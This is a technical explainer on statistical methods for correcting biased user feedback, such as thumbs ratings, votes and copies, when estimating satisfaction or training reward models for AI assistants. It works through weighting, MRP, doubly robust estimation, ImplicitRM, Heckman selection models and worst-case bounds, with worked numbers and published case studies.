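$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{participants}} \frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

Person $i$ takes part with probability $p_i$ and has a contribution $u_i$, such as a vote or an update from a phone. When they take part, $u_i/p_i$ is added to the sum, so on average they add $u_i$, the same as if everyone took part. Every $p_i$ must be above zero, and the developer must know or estimate it correctly for each participant.

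Suppose the developer of the assistant with a million users knew that 1% of people who prefer concise answers vote, compared with 3% of people who prefer detailed ones. Each concise vote would get a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and each detailed vote a weight of 1/0.03, or about 33.3. The 6,000 concise votes would represent 600,000 people and the 12,000 detailed votes 400,000, which restores the correct 60% share for concise answers.

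Unequal weights cost some precision. With weights $w_i$, the votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. Here that is $1{,}000{,}000^2 / (6{,}000 \times 100^2 + 12{,}000 \times 33.3^2)$, so the 18,000 votes are worth about 13,600.

The developer could not get those two rates from the logs, but can get the rate for each device. If device determines participation, each phone vote gets a weight of 133 (one divided by 0.75%) and each laptop vote a weight of 31 (one divided by 3.25%). The weighted share is again 60%, and it is as precise as a share computed from about 11,100 equally weighted votes. To use many traits at once, a developer can estimate each user's probability of voting with a logistic regression and weight each vote by one divided by that probability.

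If those predictions are all 10% too high, the estimate is about 9% too low. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ cancels an error of this kind. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) note in *Recommendations as Treatments* that this "self-normalised" version often varies less from sample to sample but has a small bias.

### Post-stratification and multilevel regression

Post-stratification averages the votes within each group, then averages the groups by their true sizes. If group $j$ has $N_j$ people and its voters average $\bar{u}_j$, the estimate is

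$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \bar{u}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

This is the same as inverse-probability weighting with each group's observed participation rate as the probability. The developer needs to know the size of every group and have at least some votes from each, and has to assume that a group's voters are like a random sample of the group.

The groups can also be topics. Morandi and Viswanathan convert each conversation with an assistant into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then cluster similar conversations. They use the unrated conversations to determine how common each topic really is. The basic version of their method requires that, within a topic, the chance of a rating does not depend on the answer's quality. They call this a strong assumption.

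Finer groups make such assumptions more plausible, because people who share eight traits are more alike than people who share one. But finer groups also contain fewer votes. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, replaces each group's raw average with a prediction from a model such as

$$\log\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} = a + b_{\text{device}(j)} + b_{\text{age}(j)} + b_{\text{country}(j)}$$

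where $s_j$ is the share of group $j$ that prefers concise answers. The model treats the adjustments for each trait as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates from the data how widely they spread. The developer then averages the predictions by group size as before.

This pulls estimates for small groups towards the average. In a simplified version with one trait, a group with $n$ votes gets the estimate

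$$\lambda \bar{u}_j + (1-\lambda)\,m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + v}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $\tau$ is the typical difference between groups and $v$ is the variance of a single vote. If $m$ is 60%, $\tau$ is 10 points and $v$ is 0.24, four voters who all prefer concise answers raise their group's estimate only to 66%. If a group has 400 voters and 90% of them prefer concise answers, its estimate is 88%.

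MRP has the same requirements as post-stratification, except that it doesn't need votes from every group. It also requires a model that is roughly correct in how it combines traits. The model above, for example, assumes that age shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every device.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation uses both a prediction model and weights. Let $\hat{\mu}(x)$ be the predicted preference of someone with traits $x$, and $\hat{p}(x)$ their estimated participation probability. The estimate is

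$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{everyone}} \hat{\mu}(x_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{participants}} \frac{u_i - \hat{\mu}(x_i)}{\hat{p}(x_i)}$$

The first part averages the predictions over the whole population. The second corrects them by the participants' weighted prediction errors.

Suppose again that device determines participation. A crude model that predicts 50% for everybody is ten points too low, but with the right device weights, the second part adds those ten points back. If the developer instead wrongly gives every vote the same weight but has a model with the correct share for each device, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is again 60%. With both the crude model and equal weights, the estimate falls back to 33%.

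If $\mu$ and $p$ are the true values, the bias is the population average of

$$\left(\hat{\mu} - \mu\right)\left(1 - \frac{p}{\hat{p}}\right)$$

so a prediction that is 10 points off and a probability that is 10% off produce an error of only about one point. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, rely on this property to get valid margins of error from two models that are each too inaccurate to use alone.

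Doubly robust estimation fails if people vote because of what they prefer. The prediction model then learns from the same unrepresentative voters that the developer is reweighting, and both the model and the weights are wrong.

### Groups that rarely take part

Suppose an old version of the app hides the feedback button in a menu. Its 50,000 users vote at a rate of 0.01%, while the other 950,000 vote at 2%. The developer gets 19,000 votes with a weight of 50 and about five with a weight of 10,000. If one of those five people had voted the other way, the estimate for the whole million would move by one percentage point. The 19,005 votes give an estimate only about as precise as 1,800 equally weighted votes would.

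The common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. With a cap of 500, the five votes stand for 2,500 people instead of 50,000, and the effective number of votes recovers to about 18,600. But the old app's users then hardly count. If only 20% of them prefer concise answers, while 60% of all users do, the clipped estimate settles at 62%, and collecting more votes at the same participation rates won't lower it.

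Schnabel and colleagues proved a bound on prediction error that suggests overestimating small probabilities, as clipping does, can help if it reduces random error more than it adds bias. Here the choice is close, because the five voters contribute a random error of nearly two points either way and clipping adds a bias of two points. Getting answers from 100 randomly chosen users of the old app would help more than either option, because it would cut the random error from that group to about 0.4 points.

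### Weights in a reward model's loss

To reweight a reward model's training, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss, the measure of prediction error, by its weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\left(r(x_i,\,y_i^+)\, -\, r(x_i,\,y_i^-)\right)}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ is the response the person chose, and $y_i^-$ is the one they rejected. If every weight is 1, this is the standard loss in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025). *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) applies inverse-probability weights to a similar pairwise loss for recommendations.

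In the example, dividing the weights of 100 and 33.3 by their average gives 1.8 and 0.6. The 6,000 votes for concise answers then have a total weight of 10,800, and the 12,000 votes for detailed answers have a total weight of 7,200. The score gap settles at $\log(10{,}800/7{,}200)$, or 0.41, instead of −0.69, so the reward model ranks concise answers first.

*Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that weights which depend only on a model's inputs leave the best solution unchanged if the model is flexible enough. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so weighting by topic mainly affects which topics a model of limited size fits best. Weighting by device, age or country can change the scores themselves, because reward models usually have no information about the rater.

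Very large weights are as troublesome in training as in estimation. Each of the five votes from the old app would change the scores as much as 200 ordinary votes, so a few people's quirks could noticeably affect the model.

### Whose preferences the weights represent

The target population determines what each weight should represent. Suppose Ann has 90 conversations a month with two responses each, and Ben has 10 with 30 each.

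| Unit that counts equally | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation | 90% | 10% |
| Response | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Weighting each response equally gives more influence to people with long conversations, including those who enjoy talking to the assistant and those who have to ask several times before it gets something right. An unweighted loss counts neither responses nor people equally, because it gives more influence to people who vote more.

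A developer who weights by person divides each person's weight among their votes, so they need to know which votes came from the same person. Public data often doesn't show this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses votes from Arena, a website where people compare language models. It weights votes by how rarely each pair of models appeared, which stops popular pairings from dominating. This weighting can't correct for anyone who voted many times, because the dataset doesn't identify voters.

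Even with correct weights, developers must still decide how much influence a minority should have over the assistant. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines the population's overall preference as the average of group preferences, weighted by each group's share. It proposes that an assistant should choose a group's favourite response with probability at least some fraction of that group's share. With correct scores and a $\beta$ of 5, the assistant in the example gives detailed answers only 12% of the time, although 40% of users prefer them. Reweighting corrects the vote count but does not remove this amplification of the majority.

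### The Xbox election polls

The best-known success of reweighting comes from a poll of Xbox users, reported in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). The poll collected 750,148 responses from 345,858 people during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

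The researchers used MRP with eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These define 176,256 groups, with about two respondents per group, which is too few for ordinary post-stratification. They took the group sizes from 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points off the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points.

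The estimates were accurate even for some groups that rarely use an Xbox. Obama's estimated share among women aged 65 and over was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. But the estimate was 7 points too high for white moderates and 5 points too high for white independents. Of the 30 largest groups the researchers compared, 20 had estimates that were too favourable to Obama, so the national estimate was probably accurate partly because errors cancelled out. A developer could likewise get the overall share right and still set the wrong default for a particular group.

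Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) used the same polls to show that few people changed their minds during the campaign, and that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. A fall in an assistant's ratings after an update could likewise come from changes in how readily different users give ratings. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, later applied the approach to a panel of mobile-phone users in the 2016 election and found that a single such poll was at least as accurate as averages of public polls.

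These results are encouraging, but elections are an unusually favourable case for reweighting. A person's party and last vote predict their next vote very well, and the Xbox team asked for both before the first poll. Assistant developers have no comparable record. Device and language are much weaker predictors of whether someone wants a blunt answer or a gentle one. Even in elections, recorded traits are not always enough, as the sample-matched poll of 2024 showed.

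### Recommender systems

Schnabel and colleagues brought inverse-probability weighting to recommender systems by treating ratings as selected data, since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. To test the method, they filled in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed 5% of it, favoring high ratings. They used the table to score two sets of predictions. One wrongly predicted five stars for many one-star films, and the other did so for the same number of four-star films.

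The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, reversing their order, because few one-star films had revealed ratings. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

They then trained models on real ratings and tested them on randomly chosen items. On ratings from Yahoo's LaunchCast radio, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. It helped less on a new dataset of coat ratings from 290 paid participants who had first browsed a mock online shop, where the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

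The two tests estimated participation differently. For the coats, the researchers used only recorded traits, such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. For the songs, they used about 2,700 ratings from the random audit to estimate how likely people were to rate a song, given the rating they would give it. The song test produced a much larger gain, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

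### Tests on language-model data

The main tests on language-model data simulate who takes part, so researchers know the right answer. Guerdan and colleagues took real conversations and varied both the mix of raters and the chance that each rating went missing. GPT-5 generated the ratings in place of human raters for conversations from the PRISM dataset, while people rated those from DICES, a safety dataset. The prediction model also used "persona" ratings, which imitate the judgements of a person with given traits. The table shows each method's average error and how often its 95% interval contained the true value.

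| Method | Error on PRISM (1–100 scale) | Intervals containing the truth | Error on DICES (1–4 scale) | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did much worse than no correction. Guerdan and colleagues warn that weights become erratic when probabilities are small and the traits include the meaning of a text. But the error on PRISM hardly varied between trials, which suggests a systematic fault. Their formula divides by the number of people instead of the sum of the weights, so weights that were too small overall would have lowered every estimate. The best doubly robust version learned the weights directly instead of estimating two probabilities and dividing one by the other.

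These tests were also easier than learning from real feedback. Guerdan and colleagues modelled their missing ratings on studies in which 7% to 15% of raters dropped out, whereas 99% of an assistant's responses may have no rating.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested training with post-stratification weights. The researchers simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the rest to call a tweet offensive, then removed half of that group's labels. They corrected the imbalance by copying each of the group's remaining labels once, which gave it a weight of two. A model trained on the corrected labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative set.

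For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction clearly helped only on tweets that divided opinion. For offensive language, the biased and corrected models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy scores, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the bias and the improvement from correcting it. The simulation also removed labels at random within each group, so whether a label was missing did not depend on its value within that group. Real feedback may violate this assumption.

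Reweighting gives mixed results when simulated feedback depends on more than recorded traits. Wang and colleagues, who studied implicit feedback such as copying, made the chance of feedback depend on whether the user liked the response. They measured how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained. Inverse-probability weighting raised this share from 55% to 59% on one public dataset, made almost no difference on another, and cut it from 12% to 6% on a third. The basic doubly robust method helped on one dataset and hurt on two. Both methods also had to treat every response without feedback as disliked, so the weights were not the only source of error.

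### People the weights cannot represent

Weighting cannot represent a group that never takes part, because the group's weight would be one divided by zero. If phone users never voted, the developer would know that 14% of laptop users prefer concise answers but nothing about phone users, who are the other 58% of the population. The overall share could be anywhere from 6% to 64%. MRP would still produce a single figure by assuming that phone users resemble other people with similar traits, but the developer could not check that assumption from the votes. The same applies to the countries and business accounts that providers exclude from training.

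Gaps can also appear for particular kinds of response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If only experts ask such questions, the developer cannot learn from their votes what a patient would want from the answer, and giving more weight to patients' votes on other subjects would not fix this.

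A group's few participants may also differ from the rest of the group. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures the effect of a different kind of selection, in which tests of language models' reasoning include only the problems a model answered correctly. The score on all problems was 50.7%, and selection raised it by about 7.4 points. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed only 23% of that gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The largest weight was under 4 and the effective sample size was 472, so neither of these usual checks would have revealed the remaining error.

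Weights magnify the problem when participants are rare. The five people who found the hidden button in the old app might be enthusiasts who explore every menu. If 60% of them prefer concise answers, compared with 20% of the app's other users, giving each a weight of 10,000 makes the overall estimate two points too high, the same error as clipping their weights until they barely count.

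## Correcting when participation depends on satisfaction itself

Weighting by recorded traits cannot correct the bias that arises when people rate an answer because it pleased or annoyed them. To correct that bias, a developer has to know how much more likely dissatisfied users are than satisfied ones to leave a rating, and cannot get that number from the ratings themselves.

### Why the ratings fit many answers

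Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses and receives 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Let $q$ be the share of responses that satisfied the user, $a$ the chance that a satisfied user rates, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If everyone who rates is honest, then

$$10{,}000 \times q \times a = 100, \qquad 10{,}000 \times (1-q) \times b = 200$$

There are two equations and three unknowns. Dividing one by the other gives

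$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{100}{200} \times \frac{b}{a}$$

so the answer depends entirely on the ratio $b/a$.

| Dissatisfied users rate | Rate among satisfied users | Rate among dissatisfied users | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 3% | 3% | 33% |
| 4 times as often | 1.5% | 6% | 67% |
| 10 times as often | 1.2% | 12% | 83% |

Every row predicts exactly 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so the developer can't determine which row is right by checking the fit to the ratings. More ratings at the same rates wouldn't help either. Without any assumption about the rates, $q$ could be anything from 1% to 98%.

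This bias can do less harm to a reward model than to an estimate of overall satisfaction. Taking logs of the equation gives log-odds of satisfaction = log-odds of a thumbs-up + $\log(b/a)$. If dissatisfied users rate four times as often as satisfied users, whatever the response, a model trained on thumbs ratings scores every response too low by $\log 4$, or 1.39, but still ranks the responses correctly.

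But the ratio probably varies. Suppose refusals and long explanations each satisfy 60% of users, but dissatisfied users are 10 times as likely as satisfied ones to rate a refusal and only twice as likely to rate an explanation. Thumbs-up then make up 13% of the ratings on refusals and 43% of those on explanations. A reward model trained on these ratings would score explanations higher, even though both satisfy the same share of users.

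### Cisco's model of who rates

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco try to fill in the missing number with prior knowledge. Their four-step method estimates the share of an assistant's responses that satisfy users.

1. Topic clusters. Software groups prompts by meaning, as in the basic version of the method.
2. A model of who rates. Each topic $c$ has its own rating rates, $a_c$ for satisfied users and $b_c$ for dissatisfied ones. With $n_c$ responses, the topic should get about $n_c\,[q_c a_c + (1-q_c)\,b_c]$ ratings.
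3. A model of quality. About $n_c\, q_c a_c$ of those ratings should be thumbs-up. The method looks for values of $q_c$, $a_c$ and $b_c$ that fit both counts, and pulls topics with few ratings towards the others.
4. Averaging. The overall estimate is the average of the $q_c$, weighted by each topic's share of all responses, rated or not.

After steps 2 and 3, each topic still has three unknowns but only two counts from which to estimate them. The method therefore also uses priors, which are probability distributions over what is plausible before seeing the data. Under these priors, satisfied users probably rate about 7% of the time, and dissatisfied users probably rate about 2.5 times as often. Both priors are loose, and the method uses no informative prior on quality itself.

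#### The test

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the raters. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and treated a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user, which made 62.5% of the responses satisfactory. For each topic, they drew a rating rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a multiplier on that rate for dissatisfied users between 1 and a maximum, which was 10 in the main test.

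| Method | Estimate (truth 62.5%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the ratings | 26% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Equal rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| One pair of rates for all topics | 85% | 83–86% |
| One pair of rates and one quality for everything | 37% | 19–59% |
| Separate rates for each topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
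| Separate rates for each topic, informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

Without prior knowledge of the rating rates, the models' estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. The model that assumed equal rates had one fewer unknown, but the assumption was false, so its estimate stayed near the raw average. Sharing one pair of rates across topics also made the equations solvable, but the true rates differed between topics and the estimate overshot. With separate rates and weak priors, the interval was 39 points wide and still did not contain the true value.

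The model with informative priors missed by 8 points in the main test. Morandi and Viswanathan also varied the maximum multiplier:

| Maximum multiplier | Error of the raw average | Error with informative priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no satisfaction bias) | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

The abstract gives these ranges as 4 to 13 points for the model and 25 to 43 for the raw average, but the raw average's lowest error was 2.5 points, not 25. The difference matters because the correction made the estimate five times worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often. The priors were based on a gap between the two groups' rating rates that did not exist in that case.

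The model's intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the main test, but they were typically 40 points wide, and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50. A developer given an interval from 38% to 72% can't tell whether most users are satisfied.

As the thumbs example would suggest, measures of fit did not help in choosing a model. On a standard test of how well each model predicts left-out counts, the model with informative priors scored −133.6 and the equal-rates model −134.7, a difference within the margin of error, but their estimates of satisfaction were 18 points apart. Morandi and Viswanathan warn developers against choosing a correction by this kind of score.

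The method also discards prompts that belong to no clear topic, which removed 49% of the responses. All the figures above, including the true share, describe only the remaining responses. If unusual requests go badly more often than common ones, a developer who used the method would overestimate satisfaction for a reason unrelated to ratings.

#### Whether an operator could know the rates

An operator can't read the priors directly off a dashboard, because a dashboard shows counts that also depend on how many users are satisfied. Thumbs-up as a share of all responses equals $q \times a$, and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up equals $(b/a) \times (1-q)/q$. Both include $q$, which the operator is trying to find out. This undermines the case for the priors, which is that they are easy to observe because they describe how people use a feedback button, not how good the assistant is.

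Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and suggest assuming that $q$ is about 50% when setting the priors. In the thumbs example, that gives a rating rate of 2% for satisfied users and a ratio of 2. Putting these numbers back into the equations returns the assumed $q = 50\%$, as it would for any counts.

They reply that the priors are wide enough to cover the error. If $q$ were between 30% and 70%, the true ratio here would lie between 0.9 and 4.7, which they consider close enough to 2. But that range only restates the assumed range of $q$, so the dashboard has added no information. And if 83% of users were satisfied, the true ratio would be 10, while a prior of this width centred on 2 puts about two-thirds of its probability between 1.1 and 3.6.

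Estimating satisfaction was easier in the simulation than it would be in a real deployment. The prior was centred on exactly 7%, the average rate at which simulated satisfied users gave ratings. About 4.4% of all responses got a thumbs-up, and dividing that by 7% gives 62%, almost the true satisfaction rate, without any model. An operator who guessed 5% instead of 7% would have got 87%, and one who guessed 10% would have got 44%. The simulated users also rated 17% of responses, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real systems.

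They also mention industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. Those appear to be ratios of feedback received, which again depend on both the rating rates and the quality of the product. Even if they were values of $b/a$, the share of satisfied users in the thumbs example could be anywhere between 43% and 75%.

An operator can learn the rates from a random audit sample. If an audit found that 67% of responses satisfied users, the ratio in the thumbs example would have to be 4. The audit would already have measured overall satisfaction, but the developer could use the ratio to correct thumbs on topics too small to audit separately, as long as the ratio is similar across topics. Morandi and Viswanathan expect the rates to stay valid across model versions while the buttons stay the same. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the developer should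 check it, because people who have grown used to good answers may complain more readily about a bad one.

### ImplicitRM and copied responses

Data on copying are harder to correct than thumbs ratings because copying has no negative version, and users may like a response without copying it. ImplicitRM, a method for such data that Wang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, sorts responses into four hidden groups by whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act on that opinion.

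| Group | Liked the response | Disposed to act | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copied response must belong to the positive and active group. An uncopied one could belong to any of the others, so ImplicitRM estimates a probability for each. It uses two small neural networks that read the same numerical summary of the prompt and response. One estimates $y$, the chance that the user liked the response, and the other estimates $t$, the chance that the user was disposed to act. The probability that a user liked a response they did not copy is then

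$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

If $y$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.5, users copy 30% of such responses and like 43% (0.3 / 0.7) of the rest.

The training objective uses these probabilities as labels. Let $w_i$ be 1 for a copied response and the probability above for an uncopied one. The preference network minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\, w_i \log y_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-y_i)\,\right]$$

In the example, each uncopied response counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked, instead of fully disliked. The action network has a matching objective. Training alternates between updating the group probabilities and updating the networks.

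#### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on the same three simulated datasets as inverse-probability weighting. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
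| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the gain came from not treating every uncopied response as a failure, and several older methods also avoid this. ImplicitRM beat the best of them by 3 to 5 points, but on two of the datasets another method had a smaller average error. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive approach shrank as users copied more of the responses they liked.

The researchers then used the reward models to train assistants to be safe. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ImplicitRM, another language model judged 93% of its responses to harmful test requests safe, compared with 84% for the naive approach and 91% for the best competing method. The "preference" in this experiment was a label for how harmful a response was, so the results provide little evidence about what users enjoy or find useful.

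#### What separates preference from willingness to act

A user copies a response only if they both liked it and were disposed to act, and Wang and colleagues assume that the two are independent given the prompt and response. The chance of a copy is therefore $y \times t$. If users copy 30% of responses of some kind, they may have liked 60% and acted on half of those, liked 90% and acted on a third of those, or liked 30% and acted on all of them.

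Training can stop at any pair of values whose product is 0.3. With $y = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$, copied responses contribute 0.3 to the average label and uncopied ones contribute 0.7 × 0.43, for a total of 0.6. This equals $y$, so training leaves the preference network unchanged. With $y = 0.9$ and $t = 1/3$, the same calculation gives 0.9, which again equals $y$.

The two networks are also interchangeable. Swapping $y$ and $t$ leaves the equations unchanged, and both networks have the same size and input, so the objective doesn't make one learn preference and the other willingness to act. Any separation must come from their starting values, limits on what such small networks can represent, or when training stops.

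The theorem that the method is unbiased doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The probabilities of the two positive groups add up to the chance that the user liked the response, so the developer would already have to know how many people liked answers they didn't copy.

ImplicitRM could still do well in the tests because the simulation left out most of the difficulty. As the researchers describe it, every liked response was copied, and they then hid a random share of the copies. Each liked response was therefore equally likely to show up as copied, so the copying rate was proportional to preference. Ranking responses by their chance of being copied would have put them in the right order. If some responses please everybody, one can even infer how willing people are to act from the highest copying rate.

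Real copying doesn't work like this, as Wang and colleagues point out when they contrast factual questions with casual chat. Users may all love a joke and never copy it. A convincing test would make liked factual answers much more likely to be copied than liked jokes, then check whether the reward model ranked both correctly.

A product experiment would provide some of the missing information. If a developer showed a more prominent copy button to a random half of users, and 45% of them copied the response compared with 30% of the other half, the button must have raised willingness to act by half. The share of users who liked the response could still be anywhere from 45% to 100%.

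### A second opinion on every response

A developer can also add a measurement that covers unrated responses. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using AI to generate such measurements. Statisticians call the measurement a shadow variable if it is related to the outcome but, among responses with the same outcome, unrelated to whether the outcome is missing.

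Return to the 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, and suppose a language model judges all 10,000 responses. It approves 90% of those with a thumbs-up, 30% of those with a thumbs-down, and 70% overall. If it treats unrated responses the same way, then

$$0.9\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.7$$

which gives $q = 67\%$. The judge is often wrong about individual responses, but its known error rates supply the equation that the thumbs lacked.

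This assumption could easily be wrong. People may press thumbs-down mainly on terrible answers, which a judge catches easily, and ignore mildly disappointing ones. If the judge approves 60% of all responses that left users dissatisfied, instead of 30%, the same overall approval rate of 70% implies that only 33% of users were satisfied. Asking a random sample of people who did not rate whether they were satisfied would show whether the judge's error rates also hold for them.

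### Heckman's selection model

Economists met this problem in the 1970s when they studied wages, which they could observe only for people who had jobs. James Heckman proposed modelling the decision to take part and the outcome together. In a simple version, a person takes part if $c + v > 0$, where $c$ depends on things the researcher knows, such as a payment, and $v$ is the person's unobserved inclination to take part. Their satisfaction is $\mu + e$, where $\mu$ is the population average. If $v$ and $e$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the average among participants is

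$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of satisfaction, $\Phi(c)$ is the participation rate and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. The term $\lambda$ is large when few people take part and falls to zero when everyone does.

The researcher first uses data on everyone, including those who stayed silent, to estimate $c$ and calculate $\lambda$. They then regress the participants' outcomes on $\lambda$ along with any other traits, and the coefficient on $\lambda$ measures the selection.

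Suppose a developer asks random users to score an assistant out of 10, and offers to pay a randomly chosen half of them for answering. Of those not offered payment, 20% answer, and their average score is 6.0. Of those offered payment, 50% answer, and their average is 6.6. The values of $\lambda$ are 1.40 and 0.80, so $\rho\sigma$ is (6.0 − 6.6) / (1.40 − 0.80), or −1.0, and $\mu$ is 6.0 + 1.40 = 7.4. This estimate is higher than either group's average because the model extends the trend from 20% and 50% participation to 100%.

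The method needs something like the payment, which changes who takes part but is otherwise unrelated to satisfaction. Ordinary thumbs data lack this, so the model has to separate selection from real differences using only the slight curve in $\lambda$, which depends on the normal distribution being right. Even with a payment, the estimate depends on the assumed relationship between satisfaction and willingness to take part. If satisfaction rose in a straight line from the most willing person to the least willing, the same data would give 7.6.

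#### A test against official records

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested the model against official records. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to a survey about the 2020 lockdown and randomly varied the payment offered. The records covered the whole population, so the researchers could compare participants with non-participants.

Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job, compared with 63% of unpaid participants and 68% of participants in the highest-payment group. That payment had nevertheless raised the response rate from 46% to 52%. Reweighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling left most of the bias in place and sometimes increased it. Heckman's model gave an employment rate of 83%, much further from the truth than no correction at all, and a linear version gave 77%.

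This is partly because payment and reminders brought in different people. An estimated 92% of those who needed the payment to respond promptly had jobs, compared with 55% of those who responded only after a reminder email. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some non-participants saw the invitation and thought the payment too low, while others never saw it. Heckman's model treats all non-participants as similar to the people who responded for the payment, only more reluctant, so it predicted that nearly all non-participants had jobs. The 92% estimate was also imprecise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points.

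The researchers then built a model with separate terms for seeing the invitation and for accepting it. Under similar assumptions about how each was related to work and earnings, its ranges contained the truth for five of six outcomes, while the ranges from the single-term model missed all six. The researchers had to assume that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure they chose with the help of survey staff. An assistant's developer would not have to guess this share, because the app can log whether a question appeared on the screen.

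Random payments are useful even to a developer who distrusts all these models. If participation were unrelated to the answers, the average answer would be the same in every payment group, apart from chance. In Norway, 7.5% of unpaid participants said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the most. That difference revealed a bias without the use of official records.

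### Worst-case bounds

A developer can also assume nothing about the users who didn't answer and report the full range of possible satisfaction rates. Suppose the developer asks 500 randomly chosen users whether a response satisfied them. Of these, 300 answer, and 210 say yes. The share satisfied is 42% (210 / 500) if all 200 who didn't answer were dissatisfied, and 82% (410 / 500) if they were all satisfied. The true share among the 500 must lie between those figures. Allowing for sampling error widens the range for all users to about 38% to 85%.

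*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. For a yes-or-no question, the width of the range, before sampling error, equals the share of answers that are missing, which is 40% in the audit. The thumbs example also has 300 answers, but they come from 10,000 responses, so the range runs from 1% to 98%. The audit's range is much narrower with the same number of answers because far fewer people were asked.

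The usual report would put satisfaction at 70%, with a margin of error of 5 points. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends a margin that also includes the worst possible bias, calculated as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. The true share could be as low as 42%, 28 points below the estimate, and sampling error adds almost nothing, so the total margin is about 28 points.

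In Norway, worst-case bounds on employment ran from 30% to 83%. They were too wide to be of much use, but they contained the true figure of 57%, whereas Heckman's estimate was wrong.

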